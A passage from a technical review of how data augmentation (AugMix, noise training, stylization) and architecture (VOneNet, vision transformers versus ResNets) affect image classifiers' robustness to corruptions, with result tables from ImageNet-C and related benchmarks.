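$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

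The share m of the original is another random number between 0 and 1. If m is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final image is 40% original, and the three altered versions contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain can distort an image beyond recognition, so blending in the original limits the distortion while keeping the variety.

The method also adds a term to the loss. AugMix makes two altered versions of each image, and the network predicts class probabilities for the original (p) and for both versions (p₁ and p₂). Training minimises

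$$\mathcal{L}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \text{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the original image, and λ sets the weight of the second. M is the average of the three predictions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ more. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 90% on the original and the first version but only 30% on the second, with the rest going to "cat". M then gives "dog" 70%, and the JS term is about 0.19, compared with 0 if all three predictions agreed.

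Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. The standard network had an error of 26.9%. Applying one random chain of simple operations to each image reduced it to 17.0%, blending several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from randomly combining simple operations. More mixing did not always help, since adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error to 13.3%.

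### AugMix and anti-aliasing on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes from AugMix's operations, and used no noise or blur, so that the training operations would not overlap with the test corruptions. They compared a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix to a standard one and to one with Zhang's anti-aliasing layers, which blur feature maps before downsampling them. The figures below, except clean error, are errors as a percentage of AlexNet's.

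| | Standard | Anti-aliased | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 23.9% | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 73 | 65 |
| Motion blur | 84 | 78 | 66 |
| Fog | 75 | 63 | 67 |
| Brightness | 65 | 56 | 58 |
| Contrast | 79 | 68 | 58 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 71 | 69 |
| mCE, all 15 corruptions | 80.6 | 73.4 | 68.4 |

AugMix lowers mCE by 12.2 points and anti-aliasing lowers it by 7.2, and neither reduces clean accuracy. AugMix does better on 12 of the 15 corruptions, the anti-aliased network does better on fog and brightness, and the two tie on frost.

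Both gains look smaller against the ResNet-50 in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, which has the same clean error but an mCE of 76.7. The anti-aliased network's gain on brightness falls from 9 points to 1, though its gain on Gaussian noise is still 7 points. Hendrycks and colleagues used an existing anti-aliased model instead of training one, so their baseline may not be the right comparison for it.

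The rest of AugMix's training, which lasted 180 epochs, also contributed to its figure. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, trained ResNet-50s with different augmentations for 90 epochs each, and AugMix lowered mCE only from 76.7 to 72.8. They used PyTorch's standard modules, whose version of AugMix blends images but has no consistency term. That term and the longer training probably account for much of the difference between the two results.

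Combining augmentations can reduce corruption error further. Training with both AugMix and stylized images lowered mCE to 64.9 but raised clean error to 25.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not train an anti-aliased network with AugMix, so it is unclear whether the gains from those two methods would add up.

### Training on noise

The simplest defence against noise is to train on noisy images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, an independent random change to every pixel. They also trained networks with a fixed filter at the input, either a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, or a high-pass filter, which removes the broadest patterns. These filters are simple architectural priors about which part of the image matters. The last column is for AutoAugment,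 a learned mixture of image operations, with brightness and contrast removed.

| Accuracy | Standard | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Pixelation | 58.3% | 61.7% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 68.1% |
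| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 58.8% |

Noise training adds 24.6 points on Gaussian noise, as expected, since the network was trained on that corruption. It also adds 10.3 points on frosted-glass blur, which the network was not trained on. But it loses 9.8 points on fog and 8.7 on contrast.

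Some ways of averaging across corruptions can hide this trade-off. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9%, but mCE, computed with the standard network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, fell only from 100 to 98. mCE averages the ratios of the two networks' error rates on each corruption, so it gives heavy weight to fog, where noise training raised the error rate from 10% to 28%.

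### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by splitting images into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top of the picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it disturbs fine detail much more than broad patterns, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the broad patterns.

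A network trained on noise learns to rely less on fine detail. It therefore loses little when noise or blur destroys that detail, but it has less to fall back on when fog disturbs the rest. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption's energy is in the high frequencies:

$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here X is the original image, C(X) is the corrupted one, and H keeps only the high frequencies of the difference between them. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training and the low-pass filter generally improved accuracy on corruptions with a higher high-frequency share and reduced it on those with a low share.

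In this experiment, a low-pass filter at the network's input stage raises and lowers accuracy on much the same corruptions as noise training, even though it involves no noisy training images. An architectural prior that suppresses fine detail therefore has the same kind of trade-off as an augmentation that does so.

The account works less well for low-frequency corruptions. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, it became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog in CIFAR-10-C fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If the account were complete, this training should have protected against fog. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but would lose too much information by ignoring the low frequencies, which contain most of it. Real fog also has a structure that random noise with the same average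 spectrum lacks.

AutoAugment largely avoids the trade-off, improving accuracy on clean images and on 11 of the 12 ImageNet corruptions, including fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues see this as a reason to use varied augmentations, since a single one tends to push the network towards one range of frequencies.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced a more elaborate built-in filter, VOneNet, in 2020. It replaces the first layers of a CNN with a model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The model has 512 channels of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation. The filter settings come from measurements of primate neurons and stay fixed during training. The model also adds random noise to its outputs, because real neurons vary in their response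 to the same image.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) trained a ResNet-50 and a slightly updated VOneNet on ImageNet, with three random seeds each, in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They also built EVNet, which adds a model of the retina and the next relay station in the brain before VOneNet's model of V1.

| Accuracy | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All corruptions |
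|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 36.1% | 49.5% | 38.8% |
| VOneNet | 72.9% | 35.9% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 30.6% | 53.5% | 41.9% |

VOneNet gains an average of 1.6 points on ImageNet-C and loses 2.5 on clean images. It gains 6.7 points on noise but loses 3.5 on weather, as the frequency account would predict for a front end that dampens fine detail. EVNet gains more on noise and loses more on weather. Its first step subtracts the image's average brightness and divides by it, so doubling every pixel value doesn't change the output. Even so, it has the lowest accuracy of the three models on the weather group, which includes changes of brightness.

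Yang and colleagues also found a small gain when they reproduced VOneNet, from 39.2% to 40.3% on ImageNet-C. The gain depends on the rest of the network. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), the V1 front end raised accuracy on a small version of ImageNet-C by 10.3% in relative terms with a ResNet-18, but by only 2.8% with a VGG-16.

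Piper and colleagues also trained the networks with PRIME, an augmentation that draws its transformations at random from deliberately broad distributions.

| Trained with PRIME | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 74.0% | 53.4% |
| EVNet | 72.0% | 53.2% |

PRIME raises the plain ResNet-50's accuracy under corruption by almost 14 points and its clean accuracy slightly. With PRIME, the V1 front end adds only 0.8 points under corruption and still lowers clean accuracy by 2 points. Piper and colleagues describe architecture and augmentation as complementary because EVNet with PRIME beats PRIME alone by 6.2 points on their overall robustness score. That score averages accuracy on corruptions, changes of style and adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the network. Adversarial accuracy rises from 14.3% to 30.7%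 and accounts for nearly all of the gain.

Some of VOneNet's robustness to noise may come from the noise its front end adds during training, rather than from its filters. This noise exposes the network to noisy signals, much as noise augmentation does. Piper and colleagues removed one of EVNet's two noise sources and strengthened the other to compensate, and accuracy under corruption did not change. Because some noise remained, the experiment does not show how well the filters would work without it. The same study also found that EVNet did slightly better under corruption without its V1 stage, at 42.7%.

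### Whether augmentation succeeds by resembling the test

The main objection to augmentation's results is that the training images may resemble the test images. Excluding brightness and contrast operations from training does not rule this out. AugMix, for example, blends images with shifted copies of themselves. This doubles their edges, which looks a little like motion blur, one of the corruptions on which AugMix gains the most.

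Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar augmentations are to corruptions and found that augmentations help most on the corruptions they resemble. They also built a test set, ImageNet-C-bar, from ten new corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues tested their ResNet-50s on both sets. The scores are mean corruption errors (mCE), scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 on each set.

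| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard crops and flips | 76.7 | 79.4 | |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 3.9 and 4.6 |
| RandAugment | 73.7 | 75.6 | 3.0 and 3.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 6.4 and 3.9 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 | 5.0 and 8.0 |
| CutMix | 76.9 | 76.4 | −0.2 and 3.0 |

TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength, loses over a third of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix and RandAugment keep theirs. Mixup does even better on the new set, although blending two photographs doesn't resemble any ordinary corruption.

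Results for noise are much worse. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the original and new corruptions. They left out every type of noise used in the tests.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 82.5% |
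| TrivialAugment | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| Random erasing | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Random erasing and noise | 85.0% | 81.4% |

Adding noise to random erasing raises accuracy by 12.2 points on the original corruptions but by only 3.0 on the new ones. On CIFAR-100, the gains are 13.6 and 3.6. Noise training therefore loses about three quarters of its benefit on the new corruptions. AugMix's gain falls only from 15.0 to 12.0 points, and TrivialAugment's from 15.6 to 13.8. Similarity to the test corruptions explains much of the success of noise training, but only a small part of the success of varied augmentations.

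A similar objection applies to built-in filters. VOneNet's settings come from neurons and weren't fitted to ImageNet-C, but its average gain still depends on the benchmark's mix of corruptions. On a benchmark of only weather effects, the same front end would be judged harmful. Piper and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested VOneNet only on the original corruptions, so we don't know whether its small gain would hold on the new ones.

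### Flat minima

Resemblance to the test corruptions may only partly explain why varied augmentations work. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose that they lead training to a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

Their argument starts from an equivalence between changing the input and changing the weights. For a small change δ to an image x, there is a change Δ to the weights θ with the same effect on the output:

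$$f(x+\delta;\,\theta) = f(x;\,\theta+\Delta)$$

Suppose a model multiplies an input of 3 by its single weight of 2 to get 6. Raising either the input to 3.3 or the weight to 2.2 gives 6.6. If an augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original, training keeps the loss low for all of these images. Since these input changes are equivalent to changes in the weights, the loss also stays low for a range of nearby weights.

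Yoo and Yoon derive an upper bound on the error under a distribution shift. The bound is the sum of the loss on the augmented training images, a measure of the distance between the training and test distributions, and a term that shrinks as the augmentation covers a wider neighbourhood. An augmentation can lower the bound without resembling the test corruption. But it doesn't change the distance between the two distributions, so the bound may be too loose to be informative when the shift is severe.

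The theory predicts that augmentations which often produce images close to the original will help against many kinds of shift. Yoo and Yoon measured how far augmented CIFAR-100 images were from the originals. AugMix produced many images close to the original, RandAugment a few, and style transfer almost none. Yoo and Yoon report that the augmentations producing many images close to the original improved robustness more consistently.

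Style transfer can still help a lot. In Siedel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under corruption by 13.4 points, nearly as much as the 14.9-point gain from AugMix, which was measured on a slightly smaller set of corruptions. A classifier can evidently become robust to corruptions without training that covers the immediate neighbourhood of each image.

### Stylized synthetic images

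Siedel and colleagues' full method, from December 2025, shows how much augmentation can improve robustness on small images. They added a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They then repainted a share of the real and synthetic images in the styles of 1,000 paintings and applied TrivialAugment. Synthetic images often have slightly wrong textures, which the repainting was meant to replace while keeping the shapes.

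Siedel and colleagues' Wide ResNet, trained for 600 epochs with random erasing and noise added, reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 97.01% on clean images. NoisyMix, the previous best method, reached 92.8% on CIFAR-10-C with equally long training. Siedel and colleagues' network scored 88.4% on the new corruptions, so even with the best augmentation, accuracy was about 5 points lower than on CIFAR-10-C.

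Most of the improvement came from the method's older components. Networks trained with different components had the following accuracies on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 77.4% | 48.8% |
| Synthetic images | 80.3% | 52.0% |
| Stylization | 78.9% | 62.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.9% |
| Stylization and TrivialAugment | 82.1% | 70.1% |
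| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% |

Synthetic images add only 1.5 points once the other two are in place. These results are the best of three runs, so differences of that size are uncertain. The method also uses outside knowledge, since the style-transfer network had been trained on ImageNet. Stylization makes each epoch two to three times as long.

Siedel and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other CNNs, ResNeXt and DenseNet. The method raised the three networks' accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from between 46.3% and 48.8% to between 70.2% and 71.6%. The augmentation therefore matters far more than the choice among these architectures, none of which was designed for robustness to corruption. The method also raised the accuracy of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet from 54.6% to 62.0% on corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset.

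### One method on several architectures

Yang and colleagues' method, Suppress and Diversify, falls between an architectural prior and augmentation. Early in training, it compares how each filter in the network's first stage responds to clean images and to copies with added noise and altered contrast. It keeps the half of the filters whose responses change least and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or reordered copies of those it kept. The first stage then stays fixed for the rest of training. VOneNet's front end is also fixed, but Suppress and Diversify uses altered images to select the filters.

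They tested the method on CNNs using all of ImageNet and on smaller transformers using 100 ImageNet classes. They also tested MambaOut, which they count as a Mamba network, although it drops Mamba's running state and relies on convolution. The table gives mCE without and with the method.

| Network | ImageNet-C corruptions | C-bar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
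| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, modern recipe | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 |
| ViT-Tiny, 100 classes | 76.2 → 76.1 | 72.7 → 70.5 |
| EfficientFormer-L1, 100 classes | 73.7 → 74.4 | 66.3 → 63.4 |
| MambaOut, 100 classes | 60.0 → 57.6 | 54.7 → 56.3 |

For the ResNet-50, the gain shrinks from 4.3 points on ImageNet-C to 1.2 on the new corruptions, and becomes a small loss there when the method is combined with AugMix. ConvNeXt-B is an exception and gains about 3 points on both sets. The method chooses its filters using noise and contrast, which are both in ImageNet-C, so it is open to the same objection as noise training.

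There is only weak evidence that the method works on every kind of architecture. Averaged over four sets of corruptions, the transformers and MambaOut improve by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with eight random seeds, its accuracy under corruption ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. All eight runs beat the 32.9% baseline, but variation between seeds this large could easily produce a one-point difference in a single run.

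The trade-off between noise and fog also appears here. When Yang and colleagues added their method to a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, the model improved from 67.5 to 57.0 on Gaussian noise but worsened from 48.8 to 52.5 on fog and from 46.4 to 50.2 on brightness.

That modern recipe did more for the ResNet-50 than Suppress and Diversify did. It combines TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix and random erasing with 600 epochs of training, and it lowered mCE from 76.7 to 66.5 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 66.1 on the new corruptions. It helped MobileNetV2, a much smaller CNN, much less, lowering mCE from 86.2 to 86.1 on ImageNet-C and from 86.4 to 82.0 on the new corruptions.

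## A ResNet and a vision transformer trained by matched recipes

Vision transformers usually do better than older CNNs on out-of-distribution images, but their developers train them with much heavier augmentation. Bai and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by changing a ResNet-50's training recipe step by step towards a transformer's and measuring how much of the transformer's lead remained.

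### Earlier comparisons

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs and ResNets of several sizes trained on ImageNet alone, ImageNet-21k (about 12.8 million images) or Google's JFT-300M (300 million images). The table shows the paper's ViT-B/16, with 86 million parameters, and a ResNet-101 with 45 million.

| Training data | Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
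|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 50.2% | 23.0% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 52.2% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-101 | 82.4% | 58.1% | 30.4% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 84.0% | 65.8% | 38.0% | 26.7% |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-101 | 81.6% | 59.0% | 45.5% | 18.8% |
| JFT-300M | ViT-B/16 | 84.1% | 67.7% | 53.0% | 25.5% |

The two networks are about equal after training on ImageNet alone. With either larger dataset, the transformer leads by roughly 7 to 11 points on every shifted test set, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters and higher clean accuracy. A wider ResNet with 207 million parameters, pretrained on JFT-300M, beats the same transformer on ImageNet-R (55.4%) and ImageNet-A (31.2%) but loses to it on ImageNet-C (64.2%). Network size can therefore determine which family looks more robust.

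*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) also found transformers more robust than CNNs, in this case to adversarial images. The original ViTs it tested had 49 to 304 million parameters and were pretrained on 14 million images. Most of the CNNs had 2 to 28 million parameters and no extra training data, though two were pretrained on even larger collections.

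Bai and colleagues objected that these studies had not matched model size, training data and augmentation. In a later revision, Shao and colleagues replied that a common training recipe may suit some networks better than others, so they used public models that each designer had tuned separately. This avoids putting either network at a disadvantage, but it doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

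### Aligning the recipes

Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are close in size and clean accuracy, but their initial training recipes differ. The ResNet trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a learning rate that drops tenfold every 30 epochs, and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S trains with AdamW, a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve, and RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. Bai and colleagues had already cut DeiT's usual 300 epochs to 100 and dropped random erasing and two other regularizers.

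They then changed the ResNet's schedule, optimizer and augmentation in turn, keeping a change only if it helped.

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE as reported) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50, default | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| Cosine schedule | 77.4% | 3.3% | 56.9 | 8.4% |
| Cosine, AdamW | 76.4% | 3.1% | 59.3 | 8.1% |
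| Cosine, SGD, RandAugment + Mixup | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| Cosine, SGD, RandAugment + CutMix | 76.7% | 6.3% | 56.3 | 7.1% |
| Cosine, SGD, Mixup + CutMix | 77.1% | 6.1% | 55.1 | 8.8% |
| Cosine, SGD, all three | 76.4% | 5.5% | 54.0 | 9.1% |
| Cosine, AdamW, all three (DeiT-S's recipe) | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |

The ImageNet-C column probably shows plain average error rather than the usual mCE, which divides a model's errors by AlexNet's. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of about 77 and a plain average error of about 61%, and the 57.9 in the table is much closer to the second figure. The column's figures can still be compared with each other, but probably not with mCEs from other studies.

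The cosine schedule lowers the ImageNet-C score by 1.0 point and changes the other two shifted scores by 0.1, which is too little to interpret. Bai and colleagues give one result per recipe, and chance differences between training runs are often larger on shifted images than on ordinary ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that accuracy across repeated ResNet-18 training runs had a standard deviation of 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.034 on ImageNet's own distribution.

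Switching to AdamW makes the ResNet worse on all four measures, so Bai and colleagues went back to SGD. A ResNet-50 trained exactly like DeiT-S, with AdamW, scores 55.6 on ImageNet-C (lower is better), while one trained with the same three augmentations and SGD scores 54.0. This supports Shao and colleagues' objection to using the same recipe for both architectures.

Augmentation has the largest effect, but adding more doesn't always help. RandAugment with Mixup gives the ResNet its best score on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet and ties for the best on ImageNet-A. Adding CutMix makes all three scores worse. CutMix with RandAugment lowers accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 8.4% without strong augmentation to 7.1%. Bai and colleagues did not test each augmentation alone on these images, so Mixup alone might account for much of the gain.

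### How much of the gap the recipe closes

Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's architecture is the key to its robustness on these tests, and that changes to the training setup have only "subtle effects". They did not calculate what share of the gap the better recipe closes, but their figures allow it:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{best ResNet} - \text{default ResNet}}{\text{DeiT-S} - \text{default ResNet}}$$

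On ImageNet-C, the best recipe lowers the ResNet's score from 57.9 to 52.3. This closes 5.6 points of the original 9.9-point gap between the ResNet and the vision transformer, which scored 48.0.

| Test set | Original gap | Closed by the best recipe | Left over | Share closed | Share left over | Share closed by DeiT-S's exact recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 9.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 34% | 66% | 14% |
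| ImageNet-C | 9.9 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 57% | 43% | 23% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 53% | 47% | −2% |

The recipe closes more than half of the gap on two of the three test sets, so its effect is hard to call subtle. Bai and colleagues report a gain of 4.6 points on ImageNet-C, but they measure it from the network that already had the cosine schedule. Their conclusion does fit the last column, where copying DeiT-S's recipe exactly closes less than a quarter of the gap on every test set.

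ImageNet-A is the only test on which most of the gap remains, but it is also the least suitable for this comparison because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Some of the remaining gap may also come from clean accuracy. The ResNet with the best recipe scores 75.7% on clean images, 1.1 points below DeiT-S, so the two are less closely matched than at the start. Part of the ResNet's improvement on ImageNet-C may come from overlap between its training augmentations and the test corruptions. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) warns that RandAugment has this overlap and could make such comparisons unfair. DeiT-S had RandAugment from the start and the default ResNet did not, so the overlap may also have inflated the original gap of 9.9 points.

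### Distillation in both directions

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities that a trained teacher assigns to each image. Bai and colleagues used distillation to test whether a ResNet could acquire the transformer's robustness by learning from the transformer's outputs. All the networks below were trained with DeiT-S's recipe.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE as reported) | Stylized-ImageNet |
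|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no teacher | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 76.7% | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S, no teacher | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Each student is about as robust as a network of the same architecture trained without a teacher. The ResNet improves by only 0.7 to 1.6 points on the shifted tests, and DeiT-S loses 1.1 to 1.3 points by learning from a much less robust teacher. This is fairly good evidence that architecture affects robustness, because the two networks respond differently to shifted images even when one is trained to agree with the other.

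The distillation result is weaker evidence that a ResNet cannot become as robust as a transformer. The student learns to match the teacher only on training images, and two networks can agree on those but differ on sketches or noisy images. The distilled ResNet is also less robust on all three tests than the ResNet trained without a teacher using the best recipe, so AdamW and CutMix probably reduced its robustness.

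A budget of 100 epochs may also have been too short. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small transformers on 100 ImageNet classes to copy a teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. The students copied the maps almost perfectly, but when training stopped once clean accuracy had levelled off, they kept a smaller fraction of their accuracy on shifted images than networks fine-tuned from the teacher's weights. In two of three runs, this gap fell below a preset threshold after the full training schedule. Ponnock copied attention maps between transformers, not predictions between different architectures, but the result shows that robustness can still be changing when clean accuracy has nearly stopped changing.

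### A hybrid network

Bai and colleagues also fed the features from a late stage of a ResNet-18 into a small transformer. This hybrid has about 21 million parameters, close to the counts of the other two networks, and they trained all three with DeiT-S's recipe. The hybrid beat the ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but scored below DeiT-S.

This suggests that adding transformer layers to a CNN helps when the training recipe stays the same. Adding the gains to the ResNet's scores under that recipe gives the hybrid about 5.6% on ImageNet-A and 10.7% on Stylized-ImageNet. The plain ResNet-50 with its best recipe reached 6.3% and 10.8%, so a better recipe raised the scores at least as much as the transformer layers did.

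The hybrid also does not show that attention is the cause, because a transformer differs from a CNN in several ways, and *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) attributes much of DeiT-S's advantage to cutting the image into patches.

### Training for 300 epochs

DeiT's developers designed its training recipe for 300 epochs. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) criticise Bai and colleagues for shortening the recipe, because this makes DeiT perform well below its best. However, Bai and colleagues also repeated the comparison with the full recipe for both families.

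| Network, 300 epochs | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE as reported) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 78.1% | 8.8% | 50.3 | 9.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |
| ResNet-200 | not given | 82.1% | 23.8% | 40.8 | 13.6% |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | 81.8% | 27.9% | 38.0 | 17.9% |

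DeiT-S now leads the ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, 7.5 on ImageNet-C and 5.6 on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because DeiT-S is 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. Against the ResNet-101, which has similar clean accuracy to DeiT-S but twice as many parameters, the lead shrinks to 1.6, 3.0 and 3.2 points. DeiT-B leads the ResNet-200 by 4.1, 2.8 and 4.3 points.

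The longer runs strengthen the case for architecture in one respect, since the transformer stays ahead on all three tests at two levels of clean accuracy. But they also show that training has a large effect. The ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score was 55.6 after 100 epochs with DeiT-S's shortened recipe and 50.3 after 300 epochs with the full one. That 5.3-point drop is larger than the 4.3-point gap between DeiT-S and the best ResNet at 100 epochs.

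The ResNets probably could have done better, because they were trained with a transformer's recipe. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) reports clean accuracies of up to 80.4% for a ResNet-50 with recipes tuned for that network, compared with 78.1% here. Bai and colleagues did not search for the best ResNet recipe at 300 epochs, so the gap at 300 epochs cannot be divided in the way the gap at 100 epochs can.

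### Patches and adversarial noise

The same two networks show the opposite result under the Texture Patch Attack. This attack pastes four textured patches onto an image, covering at most a tenth of it, and optimises them to fool the classifier. With their default recipes, DeiT-S labels 47.7% of the attacked images correctly and the ResNet-50 labels 19.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation caused the gap, so they trained the ResNet with every combination of augmentations.

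| Network and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| Mixup | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| RandAugment + Mixup | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| RandAugment + CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| Mixup + CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

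CutMix alone closes the 28-point gap, and adding RandAugment puts the ResNet ahead of DeiT-S. When both networks train with all three augmentations, their scores differ by less than a point. The ResNet with CutMix and RandAugment also leads under a stronger attack with ten patches, scoring 34.5% to DeiT-S's 28.9%.

CutMix works so well here because it trains the network on images with a foreign rectangle pasted in, which is close to what the patch attack does. These images look nothing like ones that are blurred or rendered in a painting style, so RandAugment with CutMix is the ResNet's best recipe against patches and its worst on Stylized-ImageNet. A single figure for the value of augmentation, or of architecture, could not cover both kinds of image.

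Bai and colleagues found a third pattern with adversarial images in which every pixel changes slightly. After both networks were trained on such images, DeiT-S scored 40.3% under a 100-step attack and the ResNet-50 scored 32.3%. The ResNet also reached 40.3% when Bai and colleagues replaced its ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that DeiT-S uses. An activation function is part of the network, so a small change to the architecture closed the gap, although they count the change as adopting the transformer's training recipe.

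They also trained DeiT-S on adversarial images with the CNN recipe, which uses SGD and no strong augmentation. Its score fell to 31.9%, about the same as the ReLU ResNet's. The entire lead of DeiT-S on this test can therefore be attributed either to a training recipe that suited it or to the ResNet's use of ReLU, depending on which network one changes.

### A transformer without augmentation

That ambiguity also affects how the gap on the OOD tests is divided. The shares above come from augmenting the ResNet first and then switching to the transformer. Switching first could give different shares if augmentation helps a transformer more than a ResNet. A full factorial comparison would also need OOD results for DeiT-S without strong augmentation, which Bai and colleagues left out because, trained that way, the model overfits and loses much of its clean accuracy.

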